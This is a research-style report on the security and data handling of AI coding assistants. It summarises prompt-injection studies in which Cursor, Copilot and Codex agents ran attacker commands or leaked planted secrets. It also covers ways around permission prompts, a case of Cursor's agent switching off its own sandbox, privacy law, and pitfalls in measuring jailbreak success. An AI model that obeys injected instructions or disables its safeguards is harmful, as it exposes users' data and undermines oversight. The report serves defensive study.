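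With Cursor choosing the model automatically, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five software projects. The team then compared products and models on one of the projects:

| Product and model | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Cursor, automatic choice | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

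(The paper also gives 76.8% for Cursor with Gemini, but only 73.9% fits its breakdown of outcomes.)

The same model was much safer in Copilot than in Cursor, by about 17 percentage points for Claude and 33 for Gemini. Each test ran only once, but with 314 tests per row the margin of error is at most about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The product's own instructions or safeguards probably caused it. Both models are now old, and Liu and colleagues tested mid-2025 versions of both products, so the rates themselves are weak evidence of how current versions behave.

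In this study, an attack succeeds if the agent runs a command matching the attacker's aim, even if the command does not finish. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the automatic scoring was 99.1% accurate and that 89.6% of the successful attacks carried out the whole intended action. If that share held for the highest success rate, 84.1%, about 75% of those attacks would have carried out the whole action.

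A completed command did not necessarily leak data. Commands that gathered information about the computer succeeded 91.1% of the time, but that information leaks only if it reaches someone else. Only nine of the 314 instructions were categorized as sending data out, and Cursor ran matching commands in 25 of 45 tests with those nine (55.6%). This figure is the most relevant to leaks but also one of the least certain, because the sample is small and the study did not check whether any data arrived.

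The rates also describe attacks with effective wording. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, three of the five ways of presenting them succeeded 15 to 19 times, while the other two succeeded once and not at all. An attacker who chose poor wording would therefore have a much lower success rate than the headline figures, but attackers can test different wordings on their own copy of the product first.

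### How often a planted secret got out

In *Beyond the Payload*, released in August 2026, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues measured actual data loss. They poisoned copies of 20 real repositories with code designed to steal a secret, then gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary programming tasks in those repositories. Each run took place in an isolated environment that contained a planted secret and a simulated attacker's server. An attack counted as successful only if the secret reached the server.

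The researchers ran 1,920 trials, about 480 for each of four tasks:

| Task | Secret reached the server | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% | 41.1% to 50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2% to 28.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 11.9% to 18.2% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 6.4% to 11.5% |

The secret was about 5.3 times as likely to leak when the agent ran tests as when it fixed a bug. The paper reports a 4.5-fold difference, which does not match its own figures. Agents also raised fewer warnings when running tests than when installing a project. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents treat test files as part of the project's infrastructure and inspect them less closely. Running tests was also the riskiest task in smaller comparisons with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in the agent OpenCode, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

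In the study of rule files, by contrast, the user's task hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues tried five requests, including one to rewrite the project's introductory page, and the attack succeeded in 15 to 19 of 20 tests for each one. The two results are compatible because an agent may read a rule file whatever the task, whereas poisoned test code causes harm only if something runs it. Choosing tasks carefully can therefore reduce some risks, but it gives little protection against instructions that the agent reads every time.

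The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a leak by about 29% compared with ordinary ones. The paper gives conflicting explanations for this, in one passage that the agents stopped before reaching the poisoned code, and in another that they explored more and discovered it. Vague requests are a poor defence anyway, because they also make it harder for the agent to do the work.

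Much of this risk would exist without AI. The planted content was mainly malicious code, and a developer who ran the same tests by hand could have lost the secret too. The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show that agents are more careless than people. But developers may let an agent run code from a stranger's project that they would have checked before running themselves.

### Permission prompts

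Liu and colleagues switched off permission prompts, so their success rates don't show how many attacks an attentive user would have stopped. But they also tested a way around the prompts. In 314 further tests on one project, hidden instructions told the agent to put the harmful commands into the program's source code instead of running them directly. The resulting code contained the intended harmful content in 277 tests (88.2%). A developer who later ran the program normally would have triggered it without seeing a request for approval.

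Liu and colleagues cite acknowledged vulnerabilities in Claude Code and Copilot that let attackers run commands before the trust prompt appeared. In the Cursor case, the prompt appeared in time, but the page had made the action look harmless.

Approval prompts are probably most useful when they are rare and specific. A developer who approves dozens of routine commands a day is unlikely to study each one. A request to send a named file to an unfamiliar address would be easier to judge than a general question about whether to trust a project.

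The agent's own warnings have a similar timing problem. When Zhu and colleagues gave Codex explicit security rules, it raised more alerts, but successful attacks did not clearly become rarer. The alert often came after the harmful code had run, though it would still give the developer a chance to cancel a stolen key.

### Network limits and isolation

Limiting outbound network connections can prevent leaks even when both the model and the user miss the attack. If the agents working in the poisoned repositories had been able to contact only a short list of approved servers, most of the planted secrets should not have leaked.

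The list of approved servers needs to be chosen carefully, because CamoLeak sent data through a service that GitHub controlled. Coding agents often need access to code-hosting sites and package libraries, where strangers can also publish and read material. It would be safer to also restrict what the agent can do on each site, for example by letting it download packages but not upload anything.

Isolation separates the agent from the rest of the computer. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits identifies inadequate isolation as the root cause of similar flaws in AI browsers generally. It points out that effective defences against such attacks took years to develop for ordinary browsers. Coding tools with built-in browsers could reuse much of that work if their makers accept losing some convenient features.

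*Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how an isolated agent can still cause harm when a program outside the sandbox reads the files it produces. Isolation also fails when the agent turns it off, as Cursor's agent did. Suppose a permission prompt and a sandbox each independently stop 80% of attacks. Together they let through 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But if every approved command can also run without the sandbox, only the prompt remains, and 20% get through.

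### Giving the agent less to lose

The most dependable way to limit the damage is to reduce what the agent can read. Copilot Chat could read every private repository the victim could open, even though the question concerned one pull request. If GitHub had restricted it to that pull request's repository, CamoLeak could not have exposed the others. GitHub already applies this limit to its cloud agent.

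On a developer's own computer, the equivalent is a disposable environment that contains only the project's files. Many projects need credentials to run their tests, but these can be short-lived test keys with few permissions, so a stolen key would do little harm. This setup is less convenient for the developer, because the agent needs further access to deploy the finished program or consult a related private project.

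Cornelißen suggests several simpler precautions, such as protecting SSH keys with a passphrase and moving access tokens from plain text files into a password manager or similar store. These reduce what an attacker gains from reading files, even in a tool with no fix. Cornelißen also advises developers to inspect unfamiliar repositories before an agent sets them up, and to open local pages from other people's projects in an ordinary browser, which restricts such pages much more.

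These measures protect secrets from outsiders who attack a session, but they do not limit what the assistant's maker receives and keeps.

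## How deployed tools collect, keep and protect developers' data

A coding assistant that uses a model in the cloud has to send some of the developer's code to the company that runs the model. What the company may do with that code depends mostly on the type of account. GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Amazon Q Developer generally keep business customers' code out of training. Individual plans often allow training on the user's code unless the user opts out, and opting out can't remove code from a model that has already been trained.

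### What leaves the machine

Several of these tools run on the developer's own computer, but code can still leave it. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code runs locally but sends all prompts and outputs over the network, along with the contents of any file the agent has read. Its usage statistics contain no code or file paths, and users can turn them off.

GitHub's list of what Copilot may collect for training includes the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the repository's structure and the suggestions a developer accepts. Codex runs on either the developer's machine or OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, the content Codex processes can include screenshots. Amazon Q sends code from the editor to Amazon's servers.

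If a developer asks Cursor to index a project's code, it uploads the whole project in small pieces and computes embeddings, lists of numbers that help it find relevant passages later. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* adds that requests pass through Cursor's servers even when developers use their own access key for another company's model.

### Which plans allow training

| Tool | Individual plans | Business plans | How to opt out | Date of terms |
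| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, unless the user opts out | No | Privacy section of the account settings | April 2026 |
| Claude Code | Only if the user's training setting is on | No, unless the organisation opts in | Privacy settings on claude.ai | May 2026 |
| Codex | Yes, unless the user opts out | Not by default | ChatGPT's data controls, plus a separate Codex setting | June and November 2026 |
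| Cursor | Yes, if Privacy Mode is off | No, if Privacy Mode is on | Turn on Privacy Mode | June and November 2026 |
| Amazon Q Developer | Yes on the free tier, unless the user opts out | No on the Pro tier | Settings in the editor plug-in | 2025 |

GitHub made the largest recent change on 24 April 2026, when it began using data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ for training by default. Users who had already opted out of data collection stayed opted out. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft and its other affiliates, but not with outside model providers.

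GitHub states that it does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is only stored there. However, it may train on the private code that Copilot processes while a developer works, unless the developer opts out or the repository belongs to an enterprise customer.

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic introduced a setting that lets users choose whether their data is used to train its models. According to its *Data policies*, existing users had until 8 October to decide, and new users choose when they sign up. The setting covers only new or resumed sessions.

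A developer who opts out of letting OpenAI train on their data could overlook two exceptions. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a response can allow OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. Codex has a separate setting for training on full environments, which the ordinary ChatGPT opt-out does not change.

Cursor's *Privacy and data* describes Privacy Mode in one place as the default for all teams and in another as the default for Enterprise teams, so small teams that use Cursor should check their settings. Administrators can enforce Privacy Mode whichever default applies.

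An employer's business plan gives no protection if an employee uses a personal account for the same work. WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows staff to use personal Copilot plans on the university's code only if they have turned training off and obtained written approval in advance.

### How long the companies keep it

Amazon Q's plug-ins are closed to new customers. The other four tools have these retention periods:

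| Tool | Individual plans | Business plans | Date of terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot | No period given in the training announcement | Prompts from code editors not kept; others kept for 28 days | April 2026 (individual), 2025 (business) |
| Claude Code | 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | 30 days as standard; none for some customers | May 2026 |
| Codex | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Enterprise administrators choose; API logs last 30 days | July 2026 (individual), June 2025 (business) |
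| Cursor | With Privacy Mode on, most model providers keep nothing; with it off, no fixed period | The same | June 2026 |

Some copies last much longer. Anthropic may keep sessions that its systems flag as breaking its rules for up to two years, and the scores those systems assign for seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. It keeps feedback reports for five years. Its *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for transcripts of local Claude Code sessions that employers can retrieve through the Compliance API, a tool for auditing staff use.

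Claude Code also saves transcripts on the developer's own computer, in plain text, for 30 days by default. A secret can therefore remain there after the developer deletes it from the project. Malware could read these transcripts, and so could an attacker using one of the file-reading flaws that Forever Security reported in October 2026.

Courts can override a company's deletion policy. In 2025, during a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API content, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that this obligation ended on 26 September, although the company still held some data dating from April to September. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and responses OpenAI does not store.

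Companies can also withdraw written commitments. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that in July 2026 Cursor stopped naming some of the firms that run its models. ConductAtlas also reported that by 29 August Cursor had removed the statement that plaintext code used for indexing ceases to exist after each request. Cursor may still delete the code just as quickly, but customers can no longer cite that statement.

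### Zero retention and the strongest models

Anthropic no longer routinely offers zero retention for its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Since 9 June 2026, it has kept their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, including those of business customers that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's reason, given in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one prompt.

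By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a log records each access. On Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, the stored data stays with the cloud provider. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also describes a temporary exception for eligible customers while the company introduces a system that lets them hold the monitoring data themselves.

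The rule also applies when developers use these models through another product. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data governance*, the Fable models are not covered by its zero-retention agreements, and an administrator must approve them before developers can use them. Privacy Mode still prevents training on the code but does not stop Anthropic from storing it.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for patterns of misuse across requests while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

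This would be better for customers' privacy, if it detects misuse equally well. OpenAI had tested it only with early customers at the time and gave no detection rates. Its staff also can't inspect the content behind an alert unless the customer shares it, and a customer who is misusing the model has a strong reason not to.

### One file from editor to model

Suppose a freelance developer on an individual plan opens a test data file that contains a real customer's email address and a working access key for a payment service.

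A coding assistant can send a file as context when a developer asks it to fix a bug. File exclusion can prevent this, but only if it is set up before the request. Excluding the file afterward only keeps it out of later requests.

The company then stores the request. If the user deletes the conversation, Anthropic and OpenAI remove it within 30 days, except for content they must keep for legal or safety reasons. OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* also exempts conversations that OpenAI may use for training and has already separated from the user's account.

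That separation protects the developer more than the customer. Removing the account name from a conversation doesn't necessarily remove the customer's email address from the code, and it may make the conversation harder to find if the customer later asks OpenAI to delete it.

If training is on, the file may enter a training set. Opting out at this point keeps old and new Claude sessions out of future training, but Anthropic states that the data will remain in training runs already in progress and in models already trained. GitHub does not explain in its announcement what happens to data it collected before a user opted out.

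Months later, a model might reproduce the address or the key for a stranger. This is unlikely for any one record, and an output filter may catch it. The developer can also cancel the key, but it is harder for the customer to change their email address.

### Keeping files out of the context

GitHub lets administrators of Copilot Business and Enterprise list files that Copilot should ignore. In 2025, according to its documentation, the editor could still pass on indirect information from these files, such as a variable's type. At that time, the exclusions also did not cover Copilot's agent mode, command-line tool or cloud agent.

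The main weakness of file exclusion in general is that agents can get around it. Cursor also lets developers list files to ignore, but its 2025 documentation cautioned that commands run by its agent could still reach them. Claude Code's rules against reading a file have a similar limitation, because they apply more reliably to its own file-reading tools than to every program it can start. An agent running the project's tests could start a program that opens the file and prints the customer's address, which would then become part of the context. Isolation is more reliable because it can make the file unavailable to every program the agent runs.

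Exclusion also works by location, so it misses copies. A key in an excluded file might also appear in an error log, a chat message or an older version of the file. Developers can avoid much of this risk without relying on the assistant's maker by using invented customer records in test data and storing keys outside the project.

### Filters for personal data

A filter can remove personal data before a tool sends it, before the provider trains on it, or before a user sees it. Filtering before the tool sends anything protects privacy best, because the removed data never reaches the provider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes an OpenAI model released in April 2026 that finds details such as names and bank account numbers in text. Anyone can download the model, so a company could run it on its own computers before sending files to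 an assistant.

Filtering personal data from code is difficult because a program may need a realistic address to run, and a filter that replaces the address could break a test.

If a user agrees to share a session for product improvement, Claude Code removes known types of keys before uploading it but otherwise sends source code and file contents unchanged. It would probably remove the payment key from the imagined file, but not the email address.

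OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, but gives no success rate. If a training set contained 10 million email addresses, even a filter that caught 98% of them would leave 200,000.

### Differential privacy

Filters have to recognise a secret to remove it. Differentially private training does not, because it limits the influence of every training record. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible resulting models,

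P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a very small allowance for cases where that limit fails. With ε = 1, including the customer's file can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ.

Developers achieve this by changing how they train the model. Ordinary training software calculates how a batch of examples should change the model's parameters and applies the average. The private version calculates the change for each example separately, shrinks any that is too large, averages them, and adds random noise before updating the model. Each update uses up some of the privacy budget, so more training weakens the guarantee.

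In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) tested differential privacy on Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter code completion model from the code editor company JetBrains. They trained one version normally on 8 million examples of the company's internal code, and a private version on 80,000 of those examples, stopping when the privacy loss bound ε reached about 30. Neither the training nor the tests used customers' data, and JetBrains has not deployed the private model.

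The researchers then tested whether an attacker could tell which code each model was trained on. They assumed the attacker already had a snippet, could see the model's confidence in it, and could compare that with the confidence of the model's public version. They measured success as the chance that the attack ranks a random training snippet above a random unseen one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The attack scored 0.901 against the ordinary model and 0.606 against the private one.

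This is a large improvement, but the researchers slightly overstate it when they call the result close to a coin flip, because the attack kept about a quarter of its advantage over guessing (0.106 of 0.401). The ordinary model's high score should also concern companies that fine-tune models on their own code, since similar attacks that Luo and colleagues tried on general training data did little better than guessing.

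The private model's suggestions were somewhat worse:

| Measure of quality | Before training on internal code | Ordinary training | Private training | Share of the improvement kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap with the correct code | 69.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 92% |
| Judge model's rating | 0.676 | 0.753 | 0.730 | 70% |
| Longest run of matching lines | 0.532 | 0.643 | 0.613 | 73% |

Grigorenko and colleagues call the losses statistically insignificant. That fits the first measure, but the other two losses are several times larger than the reported margins of error. A company might still accept the losses, since the private model was clearly better than one with no internal training.

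The private model also trained on only a hundredth as much data as the ordinary model. With 80,000 examples and 512 per update, it received about 156 updates. Some of the protection may have come from this short training instead of the noise, and some of the lost quality may have come from the smaller dataset. Training an ordinary model on the same 80,000 examples would have separated these effects from those of the noise.

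The formal guarantee is very weak at ε = 30, because it allows one record to make a result e³⁰ (about 10 trillion) times as likely. The evidence that this model protects privacy therefore comes from the attack that the researchers tried, and a better attack could reveal more. They also did not test whether anyone could extract a key. Planting invented keys in the training data, as Zhao and colleagues did, would have measured that directly.

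Differential privacy protects repeated secrets less well because its guarantee covers one training example at a time. If the same key appears in k examples, the privacy budget grows to roughly k × ε. At a strict ε of 1, the guarantee would allow a key in ten examples to make a given output up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely. Developers would therefore still need to remove duplicates and scan for credentials before training.

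### Whether a model itself holds personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) clearly applies to a customer's email address in a developer's file, a company's logs or an assistant's answer. It is less clear whether GDPR applies to a model that has memorised the address, because the model's parameters contain no readable list of addresses. If the model counts as personal data, anyone who stores or distributes it may have legal duties to the people whose details it memorised.

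The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set and the chance of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. In assessing this, regulators should consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

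Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view that July, arguing that language models do not store personal data. The GDPR would then apply to the training data and the answers, but not to the stored model. This would be simpler for developers, but it is hard to reconcile with models that reliably reproduce rare text.

The Board's test fits the technical evidence better but is hard to apply. The 1.8% leak rate for OpenAI's models in the 2026 audit seems too high to call insignificant, but some of those matches may have been coincidences. A company that wants to call its model anonymous would need the kind of baseline that the audit lacked. The Board mentions differential privacy as one measure regulators can consider, but it set no required value of ε.

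Later rulings have not settled the question. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people concerned. The court was not considering AI models, but by analogy, a memorised record might count as personal data for a company that can extract it and not for a customer who can't.

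Two national courts reached different results on memorisation in copyright cases that November. A Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies within the models. England's High Court held that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the works. The Munich court's reasoning could help someone argue that a model contains a memorised email address, although neither ruling decides what counts as personal data.

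### How erasure can work

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company had no lawful basis for using it. If a company can find a customer's address in its logs and future training sets, deleting it is fairly easy. Removing the address from a model already trained on it is much harder.

Retraining the model without the record is the most reliable method, but a company can't afford to do it for every request. Unlearning is cheaper but, as in the AIXCoder test, can make other leaks more likely. An output filter can block the address quickly, but the address stays in the model. Whether a filter is legally enough depends partly on whether the model itself counts as personal data.

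The Board's opinion allows regulators to order a company that trained a model unlawfully to erase the unlawfully used data or, in serious cases, the model itself. This gives companies a strong reason to check their data before training, but erasing a whole model over a single email address would be drastic.

The customer in the example has no account with the assistant's maker, so they cannot use its privacy settings. The developer can opt out for them, but may not realise that the file contains real data.

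### Who answers for a developer's upload

Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller and carries most of the responsibility. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions under a contract. When an employee uses a coding assistant on a business plan, the employer is normally the controller of its customers' data and the assistant's maker is the processor.

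Personal accounts can fall outside this arrangement. Cursor's data processing agreement, for example, does not apply to individual plans. An employee who uploads customers' details through such a plan may be sending them to a company that has no suitable contract with the employer. The employer would probably still be responsible to those customers for poor safeguards. If the upload counts as a data breach that puts people at risk, the employer generally has 72 hours after discovering it to notify the regulator.

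A freelance developer has no employer to share this responsibility. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but this exemption doesn't cover paid work for a client. Depending on the contract, the developer is either the client's processor, who needs permission to pass the data on, or a controller in their own right.

If the assistant's maker trains on the file for its own purposes, the maker becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The developer's choice to leave training on does not count as consent from the customers whose details are in the file. Companies often rely on legitimate interests instead, which requires them to show that the training is necessary and that people's rights do not outweigh those interests. The maker will find it difficult to argue that customers of an unrelated business could reasonably have expected their details to be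 used to train a coding model.

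## How far the success rates and leak counts can be compared

Published results for coding assistants run from under 2% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the testers counted. The figures are therefore rarely a sound basis for ranking products tested in different studies. Comparisons within one study are much more reliable, as long as the judge makes similar mistakes on both sets of responses.

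| Study | Product or model | Attacker | What counted | Out of | Who judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2024 | Copilot 1.211.0; Amazon Q 1.12.0 | User | Output that broke a usage policy | Attempts at 80 requests | GPT-4 | 99.4%; 46.3% |
| JAWS-Bench, 2025 | Seven models in OpenHands | User | A program that ran without errors | Attempts at 182 requests | A judge model, then an agent that ran the code | 27% |
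| *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, 2026 | Copilot Chat 0.30.3 | User | Specific, actionable output | 816 attempts in four sessions | The researchers and two experts | 100% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Code with Mythos 5.1 | User | Any response except a refusal | 610 runs of 61 prompts | Anthropic | 9.7% |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Cursor | Third party | A command that matched the attacker's aim | 314 tests per project | Software, with a sample checked by hand | 66.9% to 84.1% |
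| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Third party | A secret that reached a test server | About 480 trials per task | The test server | 8.6% to 45.5% |
| Niu and colleagues, 2023 | The original Codex model | User | Personal data that matched public code | 2,560 outputs | Two reviewers | 1.7% |
| Ge and colleagues, 2026 | Three OpenAI models | User | Personal data that matched public code | 6,000 outputs per model | Two reviewers | 1.8% |
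| Cheng and colleagues, 2024 | Copilot 1.211.0 | User | An email address that matched the user's profile | 712 accounts that displayed one | Comparison with profiles | 7.6% |
| Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024 | Copilot in mid-2023 | User | A key that appeared on GitHub | 8,127 suggestions | GitHub search | 2.5% |

JAWS-Bench reports a much lower attack success rate than the Copilot Chat tests, but it counted only programs that ran, while the Copilot testers did not report checking whether the code ran. The JAWS-Bench rate would have been 58% if it had counted all the output its judge found harmful.

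*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same quantity, and each test must measure that quantity accurately. A medical trial that reported two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled. Most pairs of rows in the table also fail the first condition. The two audits of personal data are the closest to comparable, but their outputs differed greatly in length.

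### Thirteen collections of malicious requests

Young and Moody reviewed thirteen shared collections of requests for malicious code, released between 2023 and 2025, and found that they differ too much to make studies easier to compare. The smallest has 100 requests, of which only about ten concern malware, and the largest has 12,662. Some have no formal categories, while one lists 41 attack techniques. Young and Moody had to merge the schemes into 22 categories of their own. Ransomware and phishing appear in at least seven collections, but attacks on firmware, the software built into a device, account for only about 50 requests in total.

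The mix of requests matters even more. Since models tend to refuse harmful explanations more reliably than harmful programs, a collection with more explanations will usually produce a higher refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for explanations and 60% of requests for programs. In the collection AdvBench, only 129 of the 520 requests ask for a program, so the model would refuse

(129 × 0.60 + 391 × 0.95) / 520 ≈ 0.86

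or 86%. RMCBench consists entirely of requests for code, so the same model would refuse 60% there.

*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) has since separated requests for programs from requests for knowledge. Five judge models sorted 6,675 requests from eight collections, labelling 4,748 as requests for programs and 1,923 as requests for knowledge. A different panel had already sorted 3,133 of them, and the two panels agreed on 94.45% of those. Testers could use these labels to report a separate refusal rate for each kind.

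The way prompts are selected can also distort a success rate. Scam2Prompt kept 1,559 innocent-looking requests that had drawn malicious code from all four models used to build the collection. Models in a wider panel produced malicious code for 12.7% to 43.8% of them. Those rates probably overstate how often such requests produce malicious code, because the collection left out those that failed on any of the four original models.

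### What agreement between judges can show

None of the thirteen collections reports Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels. This statistic measures how far three or more raters agree beyond chance:

κ = (P̄ − P̄ₑ) / (1 − P̄ₑ)

P̄ is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over all items. P̄ₑ is the share that would agree by chance, calculated by squaring each label's share of the ratings and adding the results.

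Suppose three judges label ten responses as harmful or refused. All three call four responses harmful and four refused, and they split two to one on the remaining two, once in each direction. Every pair of judges agrees on the first eight responses, and one pair in three agrees on each of the other two, so the average agreement P̄ is (8 + 2/3)/10, or about 0.87. Each label makes up half of the total, so the agreement expected by chance, P̄ₑ, is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. Kappa is therefore about 0.73.

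Now suppose the model complied almost every time. All three judges call eight responses harmful, and they split two to one in favour of "harmful" on the other two. They agree exactly as often as before, but 28 of the 30 labels are now "harmful", so chance agreement rises to about 0.88 and kappa falls to −0.07.

Young and Moody ran into this problem with RMCBench. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), kappa for that collection was −0.001, although all 473 requests received the same majority label. Across the larger set in *Code as a Weapon*, which has a better balance of labels, kappa was 0.767. For lopsided collections, Young and Moody now rely on raw agreement and mark kappa as uninformative. Jailbreak testers should do the same when their success rates are close to 0% or 100%. (Both of these kappas describe how judges sorted requests, so they don't fill the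 gap for refusal labels.)

Judges that share a bias can agree perfectly and all be wrong, so a test also needs human labels. The RMCBench team checked a sample by hand, and Young and Moody's review describes a similar check for MalwareBench, so Young and Moody overstate the gap when they write that no collection reports how well its judge agrees with people. On 300 responses labelled by experts, GPT-4o matched the human labels about 80% of the time and GPT-4o mini about 67%. A team that switched from GPT-4o to the cheaper GPT-4o mini as its judge could therefore report a different success rate for the same model.

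### How a judge's errors shift a rate

Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 15% of failed attacks as successes. A product with a true attack success rate of 10% would score 22.5% (9% + 13.5%), and one with a true rate of 90% would score 82.5% (81% + 1.5%). The errors more than double the lower rate and shrink the gap between the products from 80 percentage points to 60.

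Testers who know t and f can reverse the effect:

a = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

For the first product, this gives (0.225 − 0.15)/0.75 = 10%, which is the true rate. But t and f can differ between products and between attacks. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But it scores one at 60% and the other at 46% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to correct a comparison.

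A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on how responses are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on three small open models and scored the responses in several ways. One method, which translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data, had a 96.0% success rate when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate was only 2.7% when a judge model rated how specific and convincing the answers were. In a sample of 50 responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

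A trained classifier gave the translation method 62.7%, far above the judge model's score, but gave a method based on fictional scenarios 0%, compared with the judge model's 37.3%. Because the classifier's score is higher in one case and lower in the other, no fixed adjustment would convert one score into the other. Without human labels for each response, the study can't show which scorer was right.

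Testers also disagree about partial answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts a partly successful response as a success, while the Copilot Chat study counted it as a failure. Some judge models refuse to judge some cases, as one of the five in *Code as a Weapon* did for 123 of the 6,675 requests. A test that drops such cases may exclude the most harmful ones.

### One attempt or many

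If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A tester could accurately report a success rate of either 5% or 64% for the same product, depending on whether the rate is for a single attempt or for at least one success in 20 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave two jailbreak methods different numbers of tries. One method scored 89% against Llama 2 13B and the other 31%, but the testers had drawn 392 responses per request for the first and only one for the second. Even a 1% chance of success per response would produce at least one success in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

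The calculation assumes that every request has the same chance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead treats the chance for each request as unknown. An average of 5% can then lead to very different results:

| How the 5% average arises | Requests that succeed within 20 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Every request has a 5% chance each time | 64% |
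| Most requests have almost no chance and a few have a high one | 23% |
| One request in 20 always works and the rest never do | 5% |

(The middle row assumes that the chances follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 1.9.)

An attempt can also affect later ones, because a refusal may stay in the context, or the attacker may learn from the attempt or be banned. If the model always picks its most likely next token, repeating a prompt should produce the same answer.

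Temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, can raise a success rate without making the average response more harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 at many temperatures. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose steadily. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, and 49 attempts were often enough for at least one to succeed.

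A new jailbreak method should have to outperform simply repeating the request. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model. The two studies did not use identical judges. Many of the 160 requests were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so 83% is too high as a measure of danger. Even so, much of a complicated method's success may come from the number of tries.

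More attempts also create more chances for a judging error. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, it will flag at least one in a batch of 100 harmless responses about 87% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. The refusal-phrase test counted at least one success for every request, and the judge model did so for half of them. They conclude that a single refusal can hide unsafe behaviour. This is probably right, but some of the successes may be judging errors, because the responses included incoherent and irrelevant text.

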